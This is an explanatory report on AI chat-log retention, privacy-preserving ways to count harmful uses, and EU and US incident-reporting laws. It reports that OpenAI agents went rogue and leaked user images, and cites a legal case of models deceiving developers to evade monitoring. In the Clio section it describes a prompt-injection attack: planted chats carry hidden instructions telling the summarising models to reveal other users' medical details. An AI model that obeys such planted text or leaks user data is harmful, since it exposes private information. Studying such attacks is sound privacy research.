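| Ordinary consumer chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Chats the user deletes | Gone within 30 days | Gone within 30 days | Gone from the account, but kept for up to 3 years if a reviewer had read them |
| Flagged content | Longer if law or security requires it | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 | No separate period for consumer chats |
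| Business use through the API | Up to 30 days by default | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | 55 days for abuse monitoring |

Microsoft also kept consumer chats with its assistant, Copilot, for 18 months by default in 2025. On OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu plans, the customer's administrators set how long chats are kept. A developer may have years of conversations from a chat app user who never deletes anything, but only a month's worth from a business that sends the same prompts through the API. Investigators can therefore learn a lot from surviving chats about ordinary consumers, but almost nothing about companies' products built on the same model.

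OpenAI's 30-day limit on keeping API logs has exceptions for legal duties and for preventing harm. If the company discovers a serious harm before the logs expire, it can therefore often keep them without breaking its privacy promise.

### Zero data retention and the strongest models

When a business uses zero data retention, there are no logs of its prompts and responses to preserve. OpenAI offers this option, subject to its approval, alongside a weaker one called Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both normally keep prompts and responses out of the abuse-monitoring logs, but only zero data retention also stops customers from storing responses through OpenAI's main text interfaces.

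Zero data retention doesn't cover every function. Even with it switched on, stored conversations, uploaded files and hosted agents may leave content on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes it. OpenAI makes customers with either option responsible for their own users' conduct, so an investigator may have to ask those customers for logs that OpenAI lacks.

OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers. Under what it calls Safety Retention, it may do so if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. In a separate arrangement, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs that staff may read only if the law requires it. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before either arrangement starts, so neither recovers earlier requests,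 and a customer misusing the model has time to stop.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026 applied to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic promised that, by default, none of its staff could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

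In August, OpenAI promoted its planned monitoring system for customers with zero data retention by contrasting it with Anthropic's requirement for data logs. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described the system. The two companies disagreed mainly about who should hold the data.

Anthropic reversed its data retention requirement in September, less than three months after it took effect, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under a new programme planned for the autumn, customers with zero data retention would keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Until the programme began, eligible businesses could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining any data. Despite the article's headline, this interim exemption did not cover Mythos 5.

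If Anthropic later had to withdraw a capability of Fable 5, it would have no content from these customers for the interim period. The records would exist under the new programme, but a lookback scan would need the customers' cooperation, and a customer whose product had hurt people might be reluctant to help.

### Protection for victims, or a new hazard

The best argument for keeping chats longer is that victims, who never agreed to the retention schedule, may need them as evidence. Someone whose photograph a stranger turned into a sexual picture may not find out for months. If the developer has deleted the logs by then, it can't tell the victim who made the picture or whether there were others. If users control deletion, the person who did the harm decides how long the evidence lasts. Short retention can also suit a company that doesn't want to know how much harm it caused.

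However, an archive endangers everyone whose chats are in it. The invented service with 50 million requests and 5,000 harmful uses would have to store 9,999 harmless requests for each harmful one if it kept everything. Keeping chats for a year instead of 30 days exposes about twelve times as many to a thief who breaks in. A court can also order chats disclosed, as it did with 20 million conversations in the OpenAI case, even though the people who wrote them had no part in the dispute. Users who know this may stop asking a chatbot about an illness or a violent partner. OpenAI adds that mandatory retention can conflict with the duties of businesses such as hospitals and banks to keep information secure.

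A developer can estimate how common a harm was from a random sample of chats, but to find every victim it would need the complete, identifiable archive that privacy advocates fear most. Keeping 1% of chats for a year means holding less than four days' worth of traffic at any time, compared with 30 days' worth under the usual policy of keeping everything for a month. But that sample would miss 99 out of 100 victims whose picture was made in a single chat. Keeping only flagged chats for longer, as Anthropic does, exposes far fewer people but helps only victims of harms that the classifiers already recognise.

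## Counting harmful uses without keeping conversations

Keeping an archive of chats endangers the people in them. A developer can avoid nearly all of this risk by counting harmful uses while it still has the chats, then deleting them and keeping only the count.

### Counting requests as they pass

The simplest method is a counter. A classifier labels each request as the service answers it. If the label is "harmful", the service adds one to the total. In either case, it then deletes the text. The service can run separate counters for each hour, country and model version, and can keep the totals for years, even for customers with zero data retention.

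The total includes all the classifier's mistakes. For the invented service with 50 million requests, 5,000 of them harmful, the counter would end at 54,500. Without the text, reviewers can't correct that total by reading a sample of flagged requests, so the developer has to assume a false-positive rate.

Staff can avoid this by reading 1,000 randomly chosen flagged requests, only 0.002% of the traffic, before the text expires. They can then record what share was actually harmful and delete the requests. The developer should also keep a working copy of each version of the classifier, so that it can later measure the classifier's sensitivity by running planted requests through it.

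A service has no counter for a harm that nobody had defined at the time. Suppose an image service counts requests for nudity, violence and child abuse, and the scandal turns out to be about strangers editing photos of real women to show them in bikinis. The nudity counter may have missed most of those requests, and no later correction to the count can recover them.

A service can guard against this by counting neutral features, such as whether the user uploaded a photograph, whether it showed a person and whether the edit changed the clothing. Requests with all three would include nearly all the bikini edits, along with many harmless ones. But twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, so 50 million requests would average about 50 per combination, though many combinations would contain only one. Twenty details about a single request may describe a recognisable person.

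A counter also doesn't show whether 100 flags came from one account or from 100. To count accounts, the service has to record which ones it has already counted, and a list of accounts that asked for sexual pictures is sensitive even without the pictures.

### Clio

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find uses of its chatbot that nobody had thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced it, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, later set out its steps in order to attack it:

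1. A small model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as the language and, in a short description, what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then divides the conversations into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
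4. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a two-sentence summary, again without private details.
5. One more model grades each summary for privacy from 1 (names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (only general details). A grade of 3 or more is acceptable, and Clio removes the clusters that fail.

Analysts using Clio see the titles, summaries and sizes of the clusters, but not the conversations. Clio needs the text while it runs, but a developer that ran a similar system every month could delete the chats afterwards and still have a history of what people used the service for. If the developer later withdrew a capability, it could check whether there was a cluster for that use and how large it was.

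A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so 50 million would cost about $24,000 at the same price. Tamkin and colleagues tested the clustering on 19,476 artificial chats they had generated on known topics, and Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to estimate how many people ask for help with code, but it is of little use for estimating a harm that makes up one conversation in 10,000. Even if only 0.1% of harmless conversations were put in the harmful cluster, they would outnumber the harmful ones ten to one.

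Anthropic has used Clio to find misuse. One Clio cluster led the company to a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of its chatbot to write search-engine spam, and Anthropic banned them. Each conversation might have looked harmless alone, but there were many similar ones, which is the pattern clustering detects best.

Clio's privacy rules can also remove rare harms from the count. Suppose the developer of the invented service runs Clio on a random million of its 50 million requests, treating each as a conversation, and discards clusters smaller than 50. The sample contains about 100 harmful uses. If Clio groups them all in one cluster, it keeps the cluster, and multiplying the count by 50 gives the correct total of 5,000. If they are spread evenly over five languages and Clio makes a cluster for each, every cluster has about 20 members, so Clio discards them all and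 the estimate is zero. A sample of 100,000 requests would contain only about ten harmful uses, too few to keep even in a single cluster. If one account had made all 5,000 harmful requests, the rule about accounts would remove the cluster whatever its size.

Harmful uses can also go unnoticed if they don't form their own cluster. For example, ten of them might be grouped with 990 harmless requests to edit holiday photographs. If the summarising model reads 50 of the 1,000 descriptions, it has a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten. Even if it sees one, it will probably leave it out of a two-sentence summary of what the cluster has in common.

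A developer could lower the minimum cluster size for results that only its own safety staff see and keep the higher minimum for anything it publishes. It could also record how many conversations were in the discarded clusters, which would at least show how much the analysis left out.

### Getting secrets out of the summaries

Clio's summaries are free text, so Tamkin and colleagues could not guarantee privacy mathematically. They relied on several imperfect layers of protection and tested them together. They audited 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the clusters that analysts would see.

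Two 2026 papers tested this kind of system harder. In one, *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in about 60% of them. A simple program sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting typical messages. Planted strings were present in 52 clusters, and the descriptions of 50 of those revealed at least one. Mehta then discarded clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and blanked out anything that looked like an identifier, which eliminated the leaks.

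The 96% leak rate doesn't apply to Clio, which is instructed to leave out private details and doesn't quote users. The test of the defence was also easy, since the defence's patterns included the format of the planted strings, and Mehta did not test the size limit and the blanking separately. For a harm estimate, the more useful result is that the defence cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, a loss of 41% of the topics. The discarded clusters contained only 136 of the 1,835 planted strings, so they presumably held about 7% of the conversations, or ten per cluster. An analyst who looked only at the share of conversations covered would therefore think that little was missing.

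Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Their imaginary attacker knows a person's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to find out what disease that person has discussed with the chatbot. The attacker writes a chat that mentions those facts, so that it will join the same cluster as the victim's. The chat also contains hidden instructions for the first model to copy the text unchanged and for the summarising model to reveal the details of the other chats. If Clio requires at least 50 conversations per cluster, the attacker sends 49 copies and the victim's chat completes the cluster, so the minimum doesn't protect the victim.

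The researchers mixed artificial medical chats with real ones from a public collection. The attack revealed the disease in up to 65% of cases, and when it gave an answer, it was almost always right. With 100,000 chats in the analysis, the attack worked less often but remained as precise. The auditing model failed to detect major leaks.

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and listed fixes it was exploring, including better filtering and restricted access to Clio. But in August 2026, it presented a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude's use through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published cluster summaries from the pilot. Anthropic also had outside testers try to break the system's privacy, and they could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the test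 did not consider that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could plant conversations before a study begins.

Anthropic's doubts that the attack is feasible are reasonable when it analyses only a sample of conversations. If it sampled 1%, the attacker would need to send about 4,900 copies to get 49 into the analysis, and the victim's chat would still have only a 1% chance of being included. But a study of a narrow subject, such as medical questions in one week, might include every relevant chat, and an attacker who knew the study's design could target it.

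### Adding noise on purpose

*Differential privacy* gives the mathematical guarantee that Clio lacks. It limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. Imagine running the same analysis on two sets of records that are identical except that one of them includes a particular person. The analysis is differentially private if, for every possible result,

probability of the result with the person ≤ *e*^ε × probability without the person

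and the same holds with the two sets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, *e*^ε is about 1.11, so seeing the published number can change the odds that a particular person was counted by at most 11%, whatever else the reader knows.

To publish a count in this way, a developer usually adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. If each person can change the count by at most one, the noise has scale 1/ε and standard deviation √2/ε, which is about 14 at ε = 0.1. An attacker who had planted 49 fake cases and saw an exact count of 50 would know that the victim was the fiftieth. With noise of that size, the attacker could hardly tell 49 from 50.

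The noise doesn't depend on the size of the count, so it matters only when the count is small. The table gives the range that would contain the published number 95% of the time.

| True number of accounts | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,970 to 5,030 | 4,997 to 5,003 |
| 4 | −26 to 34 | 1 to 7 |

For the larger count, the noise is trivial compared with the classifier's mistakes, which it does not correct. The noise ruins the smaller count, because at ε = 0.1 a true count of four would come out negative about a third of the time.

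The calculation assumes that each person adds at most one to the count. This is true when counting accounts, if each person has only one, but not when counting requests. If one account can add up to 100 harmful requests, the noise has to be 100 times larger. For the invented service in which 50 accounts made all 5,000 harmful requests, the published number could then be from about 2,000 to 8,000. The developer could cut the noise by 90% by counting at most ten requests per account, but the count before noise would then be 500 instead of 5,000.

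Repeated publication also weakens privacy, because a reader can combine the results. If a developer publishes a count with ε = 0.1 every day for 120 days, and the same person could appear in all of them, the combined guarantee is ε = 12, which is almost no protection. To keep the overall ε at 0.1, the developer would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 1,700 to each daily count. A single total for the whole exposure window needs noise with a standard deviation of only 14, so a developer that wants to publish one accurate total should not release daily counts first.

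With this method, the developer still sees the exact data and the public has to trust it to add the noise. *Randomised response* removes the need for that trust by adding the noise before the developer receives anything. Survey researchers have long used it for embarrassing questions. Suppose a million users each answer whether they have made a harmful request, telling the truth with a probability of three in four and otherwise giving the opposite answer. No single "yes" proves anything, because a quarter of the innocent users also say yes. If the true rate is *p*, the expected share of yeses is

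share of yeses = ¾ × *p* + ¼ × (1 − *p*) = ¼ + *p*/2

so the developer can estimate *p* as 2 × (share of yeses − ¼). This is the Rogan–Gladen correction for a classifier with a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%, and it has the same weakness when harm is rare. If 100 of the million users made a harmful request, *p* is 0.01% and the expected share of yeses is 25.005%. The standard error of that share is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000,000), or 0.043%, and doubling it gives 0.087% for *p*, nearly nine times the true rate. The estimate could easily be minus 1,000 users or plus 1,500.

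Randomised response with these probabilities has an ε of about 1.1. If the developer had collected honest answers and added Laplace noise with the same ε to the count, the standard deviation would have been 1.3 users instead of 870. Randomised response would need about 1.9 billion users to bring its standard error down to a fifth of the true rate. It is therefore useful for measuring common behaviour, such as whether people tried a feature, but impractical for measuring rare harm.

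It is also a poor fit for a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers, which have to read the request anyway to answer it. It suits a survey, or a model that runs on the user's own phone. With a model on the phone, a more accurate alternative is to have phones send encrypted reports to a sealed program that can release only noisy totals and whose code outsiders can check. The developer then gets nearly the accuracy of the first method without seeing anyone's answer.

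### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Another approach is to keep the text but prevent the developer's staff from accessing it. OpenAI previewed a system of this kind, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. It is meant for business customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's earlier safety systems checked these customers' requests one at a time, so they could miss misuse that shows only when several requests are considered together.

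On 22 September, OpenAI began to introduce a system that stores selected exchanges with the customer, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective that draws on OpenAI's technical instructions. The system selects an exchange if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling rule picks it, then encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The customer must leave them there for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are, but no copy. If the customer manages its own encryption key, OpenAI can't open the records with its key alone.

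Automated systems then look for patterns across related exchanges. When they find one, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, while the customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. In a variant now called Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted logs on its own servers for some customers. Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

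For a harm estimate, the alerts work like counters, and like counters they miss harms that had no category at the time. But the text is stored for up to 30 days, so it could be checked again. In principle, OpenAI could send a new classifier to the customers' storage and get back only a total. The random sample would be more useful for this than the flagged exchanges, which the old classifiers chose. If the sampling rule had picked 1% of the invented service's 50 million requests, the stored records would include about 50 harmful ones, giving an estimate of 5,000 with an interval from about 3,700 to 6,600. OpenAI's preview doesn't describe such a use. The customers would have to agree to it, and someone would have to identify the new harm within the 30 days.

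A related OpenAI system monitors for agents that misinterpret their instructions when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the reason attached to an alert can be blank for requests with zero data retention, so a count of alerts might not show what the agents did. The system does not cover requests sent through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's main text interfaces, and the company warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history. Counting them would give a minimum for some kinds of request and nothing for others, and some alerts would be false.

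Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on such privacy technology, acknowledges in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that it brings new difficulties, including with incidents and appeals. Handling either usually requires someone to see what was said.

### Fifty-three pictures without owners

A developer can also keep the content and delete its link to the person, which is the reverse of what a counter does. This is *de-identification*, and OpenAI discovered its drawbacks in September 2026 after a leak. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that the 53 ChatGPT images the company's agents had posted online came from accounts whose settings let OpenAI train on their data. Before training, OpenAI removes the account details, and a version of its Privacy Filter strips out names, contact details and account numbers.

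OpenAI could count the images but said it could not link them to accounts. The step that protected the users also prevented the company from telling them what had happened. Nobody can work out how many users there were either, and anywhere from one to 53 people may have uploaded the 53 images.

The people in the pictures may have had less protection than the account holders. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a tool that masks personal information in text. Such a tool can remove a name from the chat around a picture, but not a face in the picture or the address on a photographed letter. Constantin reports that three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anonymised data may still contain personal details. A stranger who saw one of the images might have recognised someone in it, and OpenAI had no way to warn that person.

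OpenAI could still send a general warning to everyone who had the training setting on, but nearly all of them would worry needlessly. It could also let users submit a picture they had once uploaded and check it against the 53. A developer that plans ahead can do better by replacing each account name with a random code and giving the table that links codes to accounts to a separate team, which may open it only to notify people. European law treats such coded records as personal data as long as someone holds the table, so the developer would have to justify keeping the records and delete the table after a set time.

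Removing names may not make chats anonymous. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. About a third of the 1.24 million messages in the full collection contained personal information. The researchers removed every message in which a model detected an explicit statement about the writer's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked another copy of the model to guess each volunteer's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages.

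| Trait | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.51 |

The score is an F1 averaged across the groups, weighted by group size. Most of the information about country and gender was already in the first 5% of a user's messages. The country score may be too high, because the filter looked for statements about the writer and could have missed the names of cities and local companies. Knowing someone's country, gender and age group doesn't identify them, but it narrows the search for anyone who has other clues, so a developer can't assume that removing names makes chats safe to keep indefinitely.

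If a developer used a model to infer users' demographics from de-identified chats, the model's mistakes could distort estimates of which groups a withdrawn capability affected most. In this test, the model misclassified half of the women as men. It misjudged the country of about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerians, often placing them in the United States or Britain, and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella traced the errors to stereotypes, such as treating users who asked technical questions as men and those who wrote fluent English as Americans. If 400 of 1,000 affected users were women and the model misclassified half of them, it would count only about 200 women, even if it classified every man correctly. The developer would then report that affected men outnumbered affected women by four to one, when the true ratio was three to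 two.

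## What reporting laws ask for

A developer that has counted harmful uses of its AI seldom has to report the number. The table lists seven reporting duties from the main European and US laws, as of December 2026. Only one requires a count, and it applies only after a data security breach.

| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Must it contain a number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
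| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Data protection authority | Yes, approximate and where possible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | A personal data breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people affected | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027) | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | National market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office | No |
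| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | A serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
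| US securities rule, Item 1.05 | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding it is material | Investors, through a public filing | No |

### Data breaches

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, explains that a company must tell the authority if there is a risk to people, and must also tell the people themselves if the risk is high.

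The notice to the authority should give the approximate numbers of people and records. The UK's version of the regulation lists the same two numbers in its chapter *Controller and processor*. The number of people can differ a lot from the number of records. If the pictures from the three accounts in the first section's example had leaked, the company would report 40 records and 12 people, or up to 15 if the leak also revealed who had asked for the pictures.

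According to Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, a company with no base in the EU has to notify the authority of every member state where affected people live. It therefore needs at least a rough idea of how those people are spread across countries, which a single worldwide estimate doesn't provide.

The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours, limiting notices to higher-risk breaches and introducing a common reporting template, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reported that the proposal was still waiting for a committee decision in the summer of 2026, so the 72-hour rule stands. A separate package with a similar name amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July, according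 to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

### Serious incidents and catastrophes

Under the AI Act, a *serious incident* is a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

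Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents. The July amendments postponed the first three sections of chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is not in those sections, but the rules on which systems are high-risk are, so in practice the duty applies to no systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Office will receive the reports when it alone supervises the provider, such as when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model.

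Article 55 is already in force. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category. The July amendments did not delay oversight of these models, and the AI Office's full enforcement role began on 2 August 2026, the date ComplexDiscovery had reported as unchanged. A voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Reports under the code should describe the harm and the victim or affected group, but need not give the number of victims.

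The two US state laws have a much higher threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely, and New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or dies as a result
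- a catastrophic risk comes true
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or dies as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or certain serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

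According to New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the text of the Californian law on CounselStack, both states ask for the same four pieces of information: the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

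The public may not see a number even if a developer volunteers one. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also notes for California. Instead, each state will publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

New York's new office may make rules requiring further information after a critical safety incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states may also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, but the frontier-AI bills before the US Congress are not law.

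### What investors have to be told

The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for urgent news. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company (SEC, 2023). The SEC dropped a proposed requirement to say whether data had been compromised. It also rejected a numerical trigger, because an incident can badly damage a company's reputation without crossing any financial threshold.

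The SEC deadline runs from the company's decision that the incident is material, so it can fall much later than the GDPR's. Suppose a company learned of a breach at noon on Monday 2 March 2026. Its GDPR notice would be due by noon on Thursday 5 March. If it decided on Friday 20 March that the breach was material, its SEC filing would be due on 26 March, three weeks after the GDPR notice. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, even if it doesn't yet know the full extent of the incident. The SEC considers it unreasonable to postpone a board committee's meeting to delay the decision.

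The rule has powerful opponents. The SEC's *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* page records a request to rescind Item 1.05. *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) describes an April letter in which five banking and finance associations asked for the item to be repealed or made much narrower. The 2023 text still appears to be in force.

### Counting the injured before anyone asks

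Six of the seven duties do not require a number, but a developer may have to count the injured to find out whether an incident has passed the states' 50-person threshold. That threshold applies to a "single incident", and neither state explains whether a fault that hurts one person a day for two months counts as one incident or sixty.

Under US health privacy rules, who must be notified of a breach depends on how many people it affects. As the SEC describes the rules, a hospital or insurer must notify affected patients within 60 days, and must also notify prominent media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state.

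Most AI reporting duties depend on deaths, injuries or other harm, which a developer's own logs rarely show. A developer may know that its chatbot encouraged self-harm in 2,000 conversations but not whether anybody was hurt, and without evidence of an injury it may not have to report anything. These laws therefore give developers little reason to look for injured people, and give cynical developers some reason to avoid looking.

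### Eleven days of abusive images

An example shows the gaps. An invented company adds photo editing to its chatbot, and for eleven days the feature makes sexual images of real adults without their consent. Nobody breaks into the company's systems and no data leaks. The company is listed in the United States, has users in the EU, California and New York, and trained its model with more than 10²⁶ operations, enough to bring it under both state laws. For simplicity, the example assumes New York's law is already in force.

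The last column changes one fact: the feature also put photographs that 30,000 users had uploaded on public web pages.

| Duty | No data leak | Uploaded photographs also exposed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | No report | Report with approximate numbers |
| GDPR, Article 34 | No notice | Notice to the people affected, without a count |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No report | No report |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Probably a report, without a count | Probably a report, without a count |
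| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No report | No report |
| Item 1.05 | No report | Report if material, without a count |

Without the leak, the GDPR requires no breach notice. Altering personal data, which could include editing a photograph, counts as a personal data breach only when it results from a breach of security, and here the feature did what the company had built it to do. The company may still have broken other parts of the GDPR, and a regulator can investigate that, as Ireland's is doing with X.

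The duty in Article 55 is the only one likely to apply. The images probably breach EU laws that protect fundamental rights, including the right to data protection. The definition of a serious incident covers indirect causes, so the company could have to report even if its users were the ones who broke those laws. The argument for reporting is stronger if the feature ran after 2 December 2026, because the AI Act now prohibits systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* confirms. According to Orrick, the ban also covers systems not designed to make such images if the images were foreseeable and the safeguards inadequate. The ban does not require the company to count the images, but the AI Office can demand information and carry out inspections, so it could ask for a count later.

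The two state laws don't apply, no matter how many people the images show, because making such images is not on the list of conduct that can count as a catastrophe.

Item 1.05 covers only unauthorised events that endanger a company's information systems or the data in them, so it does not cover a scandal, even one that halves the share price. The company could disclose the scandal voluntarily under Item 8.01. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024) recommends that item for cyber incidents that are not material or whose materiality is still undecided. The company's regular reports must also not mislead investors, as shareholders alleged Alphabet's did after the Google+ bug.

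In the version with the leak, the company does have to give a number. Its GDPR notice would have to include the roughly 30,000 people whose photographs were exposed, but that figure doesn't measure the harm that led to the withdrawal. The company would not have to report how many abusive images the feature had made, unless those leaked too.

If some of the images showed children, the company's mandatory reports to the CyberTipline would cover only those it had found, which could be far fewer than the feature had produced.

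### Rough numbers first

Seventy-two hours is too short for a thorough lookback scan, so a company that must give a number by then can give only a rough estimate. The laws allow for this. The GDPR lets a company supply information in phases, and the AI Act lets a provider of a high-risk system send an incomplete first report. A company filing under Item 1.05 must state what it has not yet determined, then amend the filing within four business days of finding out. Gerding adds that if an incident is clearly material, the company should file before it knows the impact.

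A late report can also lead to a larger fine than an imprecise one. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to report an incident, and up to $3 million for later ones, while amending a report carries no penalty of its own. The reporting provisions in New York and California allow developers to amend a report but don't require it, so an early figure that a developer volunteered could stay on file uncorrected even if it turned out to be far too low.

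Some companies told the SEC that a short deadline would produce tentative or wrong information, including alarms about incidents that later proved immaterial, and that investors would misprice the shares as a result. The SEC replied that leaving investors uninformed would cause far more mispricing. I think the SEC was right, and that the same reasoning applies to a numerical estimate of harm, provided readers can tell it is provisional.

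A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the proposed extension of the reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours to make little practical difference, because companies need time to gather details and their first notices can only be general.

A random sample can give a usable number within a day. Suppose the company in the example decides to give the AI Office a count, and its counters show 8 million image requests over the eleven days. Two people read 1,000 random requests in a long working day and find 20 that produced abusive images. They estimate 160,000 harmful uses, with a 95% confidence interval from about 98,000 to 246,000. Over the next few weeks they read 10,000 requests and find 170. The estimate falls to 136,000, with an interval from about 117,000 to 158,000.

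If the company had first reported only "160,000", the revision would look like it was correcting a mistake or trying to play down the harm. With the range, readers can see that the second estimate agrees with the first and is more precise. Reporting only confirmed cases would be worse, because the company would have announced 20 cases and then 170, an apparent eightfold rise due entirely to reading more requests.

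There is little official guidance on how to state this kind of uncertainty. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, accepts approximate numbers in a breach notice and advises companies not to delay the notice to get exact ones. The code of practice for general-purpose models allows best approximations of an incident's start and end dates. The SEC's rule covers missing information but not how to report an uncertain figure. None of them calls for a range, the method behind an estimate or the error rate of the classifier that produced it.

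Even when the law doesn't require it, a developer's first notice could state what it counted, which dates and records the count covers, the range of plausible figures, and when it expects to revise the figure. If the EU adopts its common template for breach notices, a field for the lowest and highest plausible number of people affected would take companies almost no effort to fill in.

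## What companies have disclosed after software and AI incidents

The law seldom requires companies to publish a number, so the decision is usually theirs. The table compares ten disclosures since 2018, three about ordinary software faults and seven about AI. None of the companies gave a range with its figures.

| Incident | Count | Share | Method explained? | Who noticed first | Time to disclosure | Number revised? |
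|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, stolen logins, 2018 | Almost 50 million accounts | None | Partly | Facebook | 3 days | Yes, down to about 30 million |
| ChatGPT, data shown to the wrong users, 2023 | None | 1.2% of paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window | Partly | Users | 4 days | No |
| CrowdStrike, faulty update, 2024 | 8.5 million devices | Under 1% of Windows machines | No | Customers | Same day; count a day later | No |
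| Anthropic, three bugs, 2025 | None | 0.8% of one model's requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Partly | Users | 6 weeks after the first bug began | No |
| Meta, Instagram image feature, July 2026 | None | None | No | Users | Withdrawn 3 days after its announcement | No number |
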